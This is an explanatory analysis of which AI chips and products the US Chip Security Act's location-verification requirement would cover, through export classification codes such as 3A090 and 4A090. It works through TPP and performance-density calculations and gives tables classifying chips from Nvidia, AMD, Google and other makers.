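# Which AI chips the Chip Security Act and similar location-verification bills would cover

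## How US export rules classify AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are once they are abroad. Legislators have revised it several times since, most recently in connection with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures.

Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be, from an inspector's visit to a timing test that measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. The aim is to detect smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, stress that these checks only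 find violations, which investigators still have to follow up.

The Chip Security Act defines its coverage by citing code numbers, rather than naming companies. The codes come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes those rules and can amend them without a vote in Congress.

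### What a classification is, and who makes it

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is a five-character code for a type of product. In 3A090, the 3 is the category (electronics), the A means physical goods (D would mean software and E technology), and 090 identifies the particular entry. Category 4 covers computers, and Category 5 covers telecommunications and information security, including encryption. A letter after a full stop marks a paragraph within the entry, as in 3A090.a. The codes make up the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains and the government publishes online (eCFR, *The Commerce Control List*). Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99.

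The maker or exporter usually assigns the code by comparing the product's specifications with the list. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for an official classification, and BIS can dispute a company's own classification.

For foundries the EAR have contained a default answer since January 2025. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that other companies designed, and it may not know how fast the finished product will run. The same goes for the companies that package and test chips. When one of these businesses exports an advanced logic chip, the regulation presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that it is a data-centre product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted the whole of 3A090 in February 2025, gives three ways to rebut the presumption:

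- a data sheet or similar statement from a chip designer that BIS has approved, or that meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer;
- a statement by the foundry that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the foundry does the packaging outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo;
- the same statement from a packaging company on BIS's approved list.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval. The presumption applies only to the foundry or packaging company, so a designer that exports its own chip still classifies it by its actual figures.

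Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product's ECCN, the destination, the recipient, the intended use, and whether one of the EAR's licence exceptions applies. Some ECCNs carry very few licence requirements. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes one of these, 3A991.p, which BIS created in October 2022 for other integrated circuits with a processing performance of at least 8 trillion operations per second, or with fast input and output. It carried only anti-terrorism controls, which affect a few destinations.

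A product's licensing terms can also change without a change to its classification code. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the review of applications to send certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and sets conditions such as independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of the product's US sales. An H200 sold to China under such a licence is still classified under 3A090.a. Licensing terms can also become stricter for a chip below the 3A090 thresholds. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the US government had told it to obtain licences to send one such chip, the H20, to China.

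A bill that defines its coverage by ECCN takes over the description of the product. It does not automatically take over the licensing terms.

### 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created 3A090 in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), as part of the first US controls aimed at advanced computing chips. The original test combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but had slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old paragraph a of 3A090 with the present paragraphs a and b.

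Both paragraphs use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A processor falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row below.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
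| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density rows address an obvious way around a limit based on speed alone, which is to sell several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, in place of one large one. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not covered at any density. The type of processor doesn't matter. A note to 3A090 lists graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic and custom-built circuits among the kinds of chip the entry includes.

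Paragraph c of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack or package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added the paragraph in December 2024. Paragraph c does not apply to memory that already shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The HBM inside a finished H100 is therefore part of a 3A090.a product, while the same stack on its own is a 3A090.c product.

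Most buyers get AI chips already installed in circuit boards, servers or whole racks. Entry 4A090, which also dates from October 2022, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the limits of 3A090. Paragraph 4A090.a covers products with 3A090.a chips, and 4A090.b covers products with 3A090.b chips.

That leaves products with AI-level performance that belong in some other entry. An AI server that also encrypts data is the usual case, since encryption products have their own codes in Category 5. The 2022 rule dealt with these by a general reference to any other item on the list that met the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters, which obliged exporters to work out for themselves which entries that meant. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the general reference with specific paragraphs, all lettered z, in nine ECCNs:

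- 3A001.z, for electronic components that already had an entry of their own;
- 4A003.z, 4A004.z and 4A005.z, for several classes of computer;
- 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z, for information-security hardware, 5A992 being the entry for mass-market encryption products;
- 5D002.z and 5D992.z, for information-security software.

Two servers with identical AI chips can therefore carry different codes, such as 4A090.a for one without encryption functions and 5A992.z for one with them. A statute that listed 4A090 but not 5A992.z would cover only the first. The memory limit in 3A090.c does not affect whether a product belongs in a .z paragraph.

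None of the 2026 rules appears to have changed the thresholds. An October 2023 legal summary on Mondaq has the same figures as the February 2025 text. The January 2026 rule amended only the licensing parts of the EAR, not the control list, and the April rule changed a deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made a larger change on November 19, 2026, and did amend the control list. Its opening account of the amendments covers licence requirements, the presumption for foundries and the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced, but mentions no new value for TPP or performance density in 3A090. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the removal of 4E091, the code for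 AI model weights, and still describes the controlled chips as 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z items. A copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 also lists all seven .z paragraphs for hardware, alongside 3A090.a and 4A090.a, in its requirements for licence applications.

Under an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

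The November rule changed where a 3A090.a chip needs a licence. The February 2025 text required one for every destination. The requirement now applies to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are BIS lists of countries that raise particular concerns. D:5 is the arms-embargo list and includes China. The requirement also applies to five other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the requirement for those five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Separate controls apply to particular users and uses.

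### Working out TPP and performance density

The regulation defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chipmakers usually include this doubling in the figures on their data sheets, so multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length usually gives the same result.

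The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for this. For example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures in all leading-edge chips. A larger die with the same TPP has a lower performance density.

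Many recent chips can skip some of the zeros in a matrix, a technique known as sparsity. Nvidia often advertises the speed with sparsity, which is double the speed without it. For chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices, the Bureau of Industry and Security specifies that TPP be calculated from the dense speed, which doesn't include the gain from skipping zeros. Using the sparse speed would give a TPP twice as high as the legal one.

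For example, Nvidia advertises the server version (SXM) of its H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity, so the dense figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion.

- TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 mm² = 19.4

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A data-centre chip with an eighth of the H100's computing power and an eighth of its silicon would still fall under 3A090.a. Its TPP would be 1,979, above the 1,600 at which the density test applies, and its density would still be 19.4. The H100 is below the 21,000 TPP ceiling that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of exports to China.

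The H20 uses the same Hopper die with much of its computing capacity switched off. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule and lists its dense 8-bit speed as 296 trillion operations per second.

- TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 mm² = 2.9

The chip's TPP and density both fall just short of the thresholds in 3A090.b. A TPP of 2,400 would have put it in 3A090.b.1, and a density of 3.2 would have put it in 3A090.b.2. At the same speed, a chip with a die of 740 mm² or less would have reached that density. The rule on dense matrices also keeps the chip out of 3A090.b, since doubling its speed for sparsity would give a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8.

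The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022. Its dense 8-bit speed is 660.6 trillion operations per second, and its die measures 608.5 mm².

- TPP = 660.6 × 8 = 5,285
- Performance density = 5,285 ÷ 608.5 mm² = 8.7

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
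| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside 3A090.a and .b |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |

On the numbers alone, a consumer product lands in the same paragraph as the H100.

### Chips not designed or marketed for data centres

A note to paragraphs a and b of 3A090 excludes any chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, provided its TPP is below 4,800. For example, a card with a TPP of 3,000 and a die of 400 mm² has a density of 7.5, which meets 3A090.a.2. It would fall under 3A090.a as a data-centre product, but as a gaming card it is excluded. Computers containing the gaming card are excluded too, because an excluded chip does not count towards 4A090 or the .z paragraphs. The exclusion does not apply at a TPP of 4,800 or above, so the RTX 4090 stays in 3A090.a, but it gains access to two licence exceptions that permit some shipments without a licence, Notified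 Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). NAC requires notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) beforehand, while ACA is for shipments that need no notification. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) states that neither exception overrides the restrictions on embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran. The entry does not define "designed or marketed", so the classification of chips under 4,800 depends a good deal on how the maker presents them.

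### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the goods don't move.

If a company in California ships a server to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor then sells it to a cloud company in Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the cloud company sells it two years later to another firm in the same building, that is an in-country transfer. US law still applies after the first sale, and foreign resellers are liable for their own violations. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion, although they may not ignore warning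 signs.

Under the January 2026 policy, case-by-case review of H200-class chips bound for China is available only for exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips to China. Most AI chips are made outside the United States, so a chip can reach its first customer without ever entering the country. The EAR still apply to many such chips through the foreign direct product rule.

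Renting out computing power has traditionally not counted as an export, reexport or transfer. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if it could not have imported them. The November 2026 rule restricts this by regulating the hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The control also applies when a data centre takes on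 such customers after the chips have arrived, and Morrison Foerster note that this is true even if the present owner had no part in the original sale.

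## May 2025: the four control numbers in the bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on May 8, 2025, as S. 1705. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 in the House with four Democrats and three other Republicans.

The sponsors' main reason for the bill was smuggling. In the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), the House sponsors described front companies moving US-made chips into China despite export controls. The timing also mattered. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the Trump administration had just withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement and the president was announcing chip deals in the Middle East that same week. Cotton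 argued that better security would let American companies sell more abroad, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025).

The two bills cover the same products. The main difference is that the House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, gives the Defense Department no role in studying further security mechanisms.

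### The definition

Section 3 of the Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as any of the following:

- (A) an integrated circuit classified under 3A090 or 3A001.z;
- (B) a computer or other product classified under 4A090 or 4A003.z;
- (C) an integrated circuit, a computer, or a product containing either, if its ECCN is "a successor or substantially similar" to those four.

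Clause (A) covers the chips themselves. It cites 3A090 without a paragraph letter, so it includes paragraphs a, b and c. Clause (B) covers the boards, servers and racks that contain such chips. Neither clause depends on who made the product, who is buying it or where it is going. The U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised draft from July, kept the same four control numbers.

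Clause (C) allows for changes to the control list. The October 2022 rule that created 3A090 also created 3B090, for chipmaking equipment, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved that equipment to 3B001 and 3B002. If BIS similarly moved the chips in 3A090 to another number, the word "successor" would keep them under the statute.

The phrase "substantially similar" in clause (C) is harder to apply. It refers to control numbers, not chips, so a chip just below the 3A090 thresholds is outside the bill no matter how close its performance is to a covered chip's. The *AI Overwatch* bill, a related proposal in Congress, covers products that are themselves "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". Clause (C) also covers only chips, computers and products containing them, so it excludes AI software under 5D002.z.

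### What triggers the requirement

Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification on every covered product before its export, reexport or in-country transfer. The bill limits this to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, but the deadline favours software and firmware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, estimates that a major design change takes two to three years. Cotton's office also cited the time needed for design changes to explain the bill's longer timetable for any additional mechanisms.

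The bill would require location verification whether or not a shipment needs a licence. In May 2025, for example, an exporter could send a 3A090.b chip to Germany without a licence, but the chip would still have needed location verification under the bill.

The bill directs the Secretary to require products "to be outfitted" with the mechanism but doesn't specify who has to install it. Reuters and the House sponsors both described this as a duty on chipmakers, which makes less sense for a chip that a data centre resells five years later than for a new one.

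A data centre in Malaysia that bought H100s in 2024 would not have to add location verification as long as it kept the chips for the same use. If it sold them in 2027, whether to another Malaysian company or to one in Indonesia, the chips would need location verification first. They would also need it before a change of end use within Malaysia, even without a sale.

This may be manageable for H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, reports in *The Chip Security Act* that working prototypes already run on them, and argues that a software update is enough. But the owner of an older chip that the maker no longer supports might have no lawful way to sell it abroad, because the bill has no exception for chips exported before enactment.

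The requirement does not cover chips that never leave the United States. It also does not cover a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to a data centre in Texas, because a shipment into the United States is neither an export nor a reexport. If the Texas company later sells the used chip to a foreign buyer, the requirement then applies.

### Who has to report diversion

The duty to report is narrower. It applies only to an exporter or reseller that "has received" a licence or "other authorization" to ship or transfer a covered product. That permission has to come from the statute behind the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies with such permission must promptly tell BIS if they obtain credible information that the product is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been the target of tampering.

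A data-centre operator that bought its chips from a licensed exporter therefore has no duty to report a theft, although it would probably be the first to know. For a shipment that needed no licence, there may be nobody with a duty to report. "Other authorization" could include licence exceptions, but the bill defines a wrong location or user by comparison with "the application", and a company that uses an exception may never have filed one.

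The bill sets no start date for "has received". Read literally, it would require an exporter that obtained a licence in 2024 to report the diversion of chips exported under that licence, even though nobody would have to add location verification to those chips while they stayed where they were. The Secretary could also check the location and ownership of any covered product that "has been exported", and keep a register of where such products are and who uses them.

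### High-bandwidth memory

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped on its own is an integrated circuit classified under 3A090.c, so the bill covers it. BIS had added 3A090.c five months before Cotton introduced the bill. The sponsors may not have intended to cover HBM, since their press releases refer to "advanced chips" and "high-end AI chips" and don't mention memory.

Companies ship these stacks separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows exporters headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries to make some of these shipments without a licence if the memory's bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States together make 97% of the world's HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

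It is unclear how location verification would work for these products. A loose memory stack has no network connection, so it cannot respond to a trusted server. But the bill allows physical mechanisms, so a tracking tag on the shipment might count. Once a packaging plant has joined the stack to a processor, the processor's own mechanism would verify the location of both. The separate requirement for memory would therefore matter mostly while the stacks are in transit from the memory factory to the packaging plant.

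The bill would also apply in more places than the export controls do. When Cotton introduced it, the main licence requirement for 3A090.c memory applied to Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The bill's requirement would apply to shipments to any foreign country, including Taiwan, where TSMC packages many AI chips. It would cover Korean-made memory shipped there only if US jurisdiction over foreign goods extends that far. The bill could have avoided covering memory by listing 3A090.a and 3A090.b instead of all of 3A090.

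### Gaming cards

The bill has no exception for consumer products. The exclusion in 3A090 for slower chips not meant for data centres applies under the bill, but the RTX 4090 is too fast to qualify.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech* named the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 as cards that would apparently need tracking. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* said the same of the RTX 4090, and added that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after selling them.

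The two licence exceptions open to the RTX 4090 would not exempt it from the bill's requirement, because that requirement doesn't depend on whether the chip needs a licence.

The three triggers produce some odd results for consumer goods. If US rules still apply to a used RTX 4090 in Germany, a gamer who sells it to a neighbour is making an in-country transfer, because the card has a new end user. A traveller who takes a PC with an RTX 4090 out of the United States is exporting it, because the 2018 Act's definition of an export includes taking an item out of the country. Commerce would be unlikely to pursue either person. The simplest way for Nvidia to comply would be to build location verification into every card at the factory, but this would also bring it into private homes.

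The bills introduced in May 2025 don't mention data centres or explicitly exclude consumer hardware. Legislators added a data-centre limit later. CSIS, however, describes the draft as explicitly excluding consumer hardware, and reports that the bill's supporters have described its scope as "always" limited to data-centre processors.

### Products with encryption functions

The bill lists only two of the nine ECCNs that have .z paragraphs.

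| ECCN | Type of product | In the May 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | AI chips and high-bandwidth memory | listed |
| 3A001.z | other electronic components | listed |
| 4A090 | computers and assemblies containing AI chips | listed |
| 4A003.z | one class of computer | listed |
| 4A004.z, 4A005.z | other classes of computer | not listed |
| 5A002.z, 5A004.z, 5A992.z | information-security hardware | not listed |
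| 5D002.z, 5D992.z | information-security software | not listed |

The most important omissions are 5A002.z and 5A992.z. Unless clause (C) covers those numbers, the bill would leave out AI servers that are classified under them for their encryption functions.

There is a good case that "substantially similar" covers the unlisted .z paragraphs. The performance test for 5A992.z is the same as for 4A003.z, which the bill lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also treated these products as a group from the start. ArentFox Schiff noted in 2022, a year before 5A992.z existed, that the new China controls applied to 5A992 products that exceeded the 3A090 limits. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (June 2026) confirmed that "advanced computing items" include 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs, and gave 5A002.z as an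 example. The word "successor" already covers renumbering, so "substantially similar" must cover something else, and the unlisted .z paragraphs are the obvious candidates.

One argument against covering the other seven .z paragraphs is that the drafters listed only two, although all nine had existed for more than a year and a half when Cotton introduced the bill. A court could infer that they meant to leave out the rest. An exporter could also argue that 5A002 as a whole is an entry for encryption products and has little in common with 3A090. That argument is weaker, because the bill treats single paragraphs such as 3A001.z as control numbers.

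Commerce or a court seems more likely to adopt the broader reading, particularly since Commerce would write the implementing rule and has strong reasons to prefer that reading. Exporters would not know for certain until one of them had decided. The bill could have used clearer wording. The U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), another chip bill, covers 3A090, 4A090 "or related" ECCNs, which is close to the phrase BIS uses.

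### The cybersecurity objection

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected that the bill would make American chips less secure. Chipmakers sell the same models at home and abroad, so a flaw in the location mechanism could let an attacker locate or even shut down chips in US government systems, hospitals and power grids, as well as those in foreign data centres. On this view, excluding chips that stay in the United States offers little protection, because they would probably carry the mechanism anyway.

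The group also warned of a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. The May 2025 bill does not require one, but it does require Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It would also let the Secretary make additional mechanisms mandatory within two years of completing the study. The group went too far in concluding that manufacturers would in effect be installing kill switches, though the bill does not rule them out.

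Nvidia took up the same theme in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) covered that August. The company pointed out that its processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Like the policy group, it cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia opposed hardware controls that users cannot turn off, but did not object to optional software under the user's control.

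The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that a timing test could run as a software update, would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and could not read the chip's data or switch it off. These technical points hold for the bill as introduced. The group also quoted a clause forbidding any requirement for a kill switch, but that clause was added in a later draft.

The sponsors' answer was more about trade. In a March 2026 letter, Cotton and Huizenga conceded that "no tool is foolproof", but argued that location verification would let companies sell abroad "with greater peace of mind" and open new markets. The bill would support that aim by having Commerce recommend each year, for three years, where export controls could be more flexible for products with the additional mechanisms. This doesn't address the risk from security flaws, which depends on how well the makers build the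 mechanism and how many products have to carry it.

### Relying on numbers that BIS can change

Using ECCNs would let Congress avoid writing its own technical definition. Exporters already classify their products under these numbers, and BIS already updates them as chips change. The bill sets no date for the classification, so the control list in force when the product ships would presumably apply.

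The arrangement also lets BIS change what the statute covers without a vote in Congress. If the bill had been law since October 2022, it would not have covered Nvidia's H800 until BIS dropped the connection test a year later. It would have begun to cover the memory makers in December 2024.

BIS can act quickly. Its December 2024 rule took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with the memory controls. BIS accepted public comments only afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act allows this, as BIS noted in its February 2025 correction to 3A090. The bill gives Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification, but sets no similar period for products BIS adds later. Unless Commerce provided one, a newly covered chip would need verification before its next shipment abroad.

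Narrowing the bill's coverage can be just as simple. If BIS raised the TPP limit for chips not intended for data centres from 4,800 to 6,000, the RTX 4090, at 5,285, would leave 3A090, and the bill's requirement would no longer apply to it. Removing the H100 would take two changes. Raising the main threshold from 4,800 to 16,000 would put the H100's TPP of 15,832 below the limit, but its performance density of 19.4 would keep it in 3A090.a.2 unless BIS also changed the density test.

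This power has a practical limit because reclassifying a chip to free it from location verification would also remove it from the export controls attached to 3A090. This also creates a problem for the sponsors' plan to relax controls on chips that can verify their location. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed controls by raising the thresholds, those chips would no longer be subject to the location-verification requirement that justified the change. BIS would have to change the licensing terms instead, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

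Congress could instead write the thresholds into the statute, so that coverage would change only by a vote, but the thresholds would become outdated. A limit that mostly catches data-centre chips today could catch ordinary gaming cards in a few years, and the 4,800 threshold already catches the most powerful ones. Neither statutory thresholds nor control numbers would deal with chips already sold. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that older chips may keep the same vulnerabilities when the controls are updated, so operators could still be maintaining location software on products the law no longer covers.

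## Which chip makers and products those numbers reach

Every draft of the Chip Security Act through June 2026 keeps the core of the original definition, the control numbers for AI chips and for the computers that contain them. Among US companies' products on sale in late 2026, those numbers cover nearly every data-centre accelerator (a chip that does the heavy arithmetic for AI models) and the fastest gaming and workstation cards. The data-centre limit in later drafts may narrow the bill's coverage of those cards.

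### Classifications that makers have published

Nvidia has published more than other makers. Its *Export Regulations* search page gives the ECCN for a part number, with a warning that the user remains responsible for compliance. Where relevant, it also gives the product's eligibility for the licence exception for encryption items. Nvidia therefore seems to treat some of its products as encryption items, and those are the ones that could be classified under 5A992.z instead of 4A090.

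Nvidia's statements to investors are easier to use because they name whole product lines. In October 2023 Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 as subject to new licence requirements under 3A090 or 4A090, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). A January 2025 filing, which TrendForce (2025) summarised, gave examples of products that meet 3A090.a or 4A090.a and added the H200, B100, B200, GB200, L4 and RTX 6000 Ada. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia still named the L4, L40, RTX 4090 and B200 among the products above the thresholds.

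The L40 is in the first and third of these lists but not the second. That fits its specifications, which put it in 3A090.b.

The best public evidence on AMD's chips is the January 2026 licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which gives the MI325X, along with Nvidia's H200, as an example of a controlled chip. The only evidence for Intel is weak and secondary, such as *AI Export Controls*, a blog post by the vendor Introl that lists the Gaudi 3 as restricted. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have less reason to publish export codes, since they mostly use their chips themselves.

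### Products measured against the thresholds

In the table below, "calculated" means that the classification comes from multiplying the maker's advertised speed without sparsity by the bit length. Most of these results are so far above the limits that a revised data sheet would not change the classification. The exceptions are chips within a few per cent of a threshold, such as the H20, the RTX 5090D and Tenstorrent's Wormhole. The table gives density only where it affects the result.

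| Maker | Product | TPP | Density | ECCN | Basis | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | about 140,000 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Nvidia | B300 | about 54,000 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Nvidia | B200 | 36,000 | | 3A090.a | Nvidia | yes |
| Nvidia | H100, H200 | 15,832 | | 3A090.a | Nvidia | yes |
| Nvidia | A100 | 4,992 | | 3A090.a | Nvidia | yes |
| Nvidia | L40S | 5,864 | | 3A090.a | Nvidia | yes |
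| Nvidia | L40 | 2,896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b | Nvidia for 3A090, calculated for b | yes |
| Nvidia | L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | 3A090.a | Nvidia | yes |
| Nvidia | H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside 3A090 | calculated | no |
| Nvidia | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (workstation) | about 8,000 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Nvidia | RTX 6000 Ada (workstation) | 5,828 | | 3A090.a | Nvidia | yes |
| Nvidia | RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell (workstation) | 4,128 | | excluded by the note to 3A090 | calculated | no |
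| Nvidia | RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Nvidia | RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | | 3A090.a | Nvidia for 3A090, calculated for a | yes |
| Nvidia | RTX 5090D (gaming, for China) | 4,750 | | excluded by the note | calculated | no |
| Nvidia | RTX 5080 (gaming) | 3,602 | | excluded by the note | calculated | no |
| AMD | Instinct MI355X | about 60,000 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
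| AMD | Instinct MI300X, MI325X | about 20,900 | | 3A090.a | BIS for the MI325X as controlled, otherwise calculated | yes |
| AMD | Instinct MI308 | no reliable figure | | outside 3A090 | inferred from licensing history | no |
| AMD | Radeon AI PRO R9700 (workstation) | about 3,060 | | excluded by the note | calculated | no |
| AMD | Radeon RX 9070 XT (gaming) | about 3,110 | | excluded by the note | calculated | no |
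| Intel | Gaudi 3 | about 14,700 or more | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Intel | Arc B580 (gaming) | 1,864 | | excluded by the note | calculated | no |
| Google | TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 36,912 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Google | TPU v6e (Trillium) | about 14,700 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Google | TPU v5e | about 3,150 | at least 3.7 | 3A090.a or .b | calculated | yes |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | about 20,100 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
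| Amazon | Trainium2 | about 10,700 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | over 40,000 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Meta | MTIA, second generation | 2,832 | 6.7 | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | 200,000 or more | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
| Qualcomm | Cloud AI 100 Pro | about 3,200 | at least 3.7 | 3A090.a or .b | calculated | yes |
| Tenstorrent | Blackhole p100, p150 | about 5,300 to 6,200 | | 3A090.a | calculated | yes |
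| Tenstorrent | Wormhole n150 | about 2,100 | about 3.1 | outside 3A090 | calculated | no, narrowly |

Those codes apply to the chips themselves. A server or rack built around a covered chip would usually fall under 4A090, or under a .z paragraph if another entry describes it better.

### One performance test for every maker

The thresholds apply to start-ups' chips in the same way as Nvidia's. Cerebras, for example, makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer and advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a figure that probably relies on sparsity. If only a tenth of that counted, the TPP would still be 200,000, about 13 times that of an H100. Tenstorrent sells its Blackhole cards to individual developers for desktop machines, but the cards have a TPP above 4,800, so they are covered whoever buys them.

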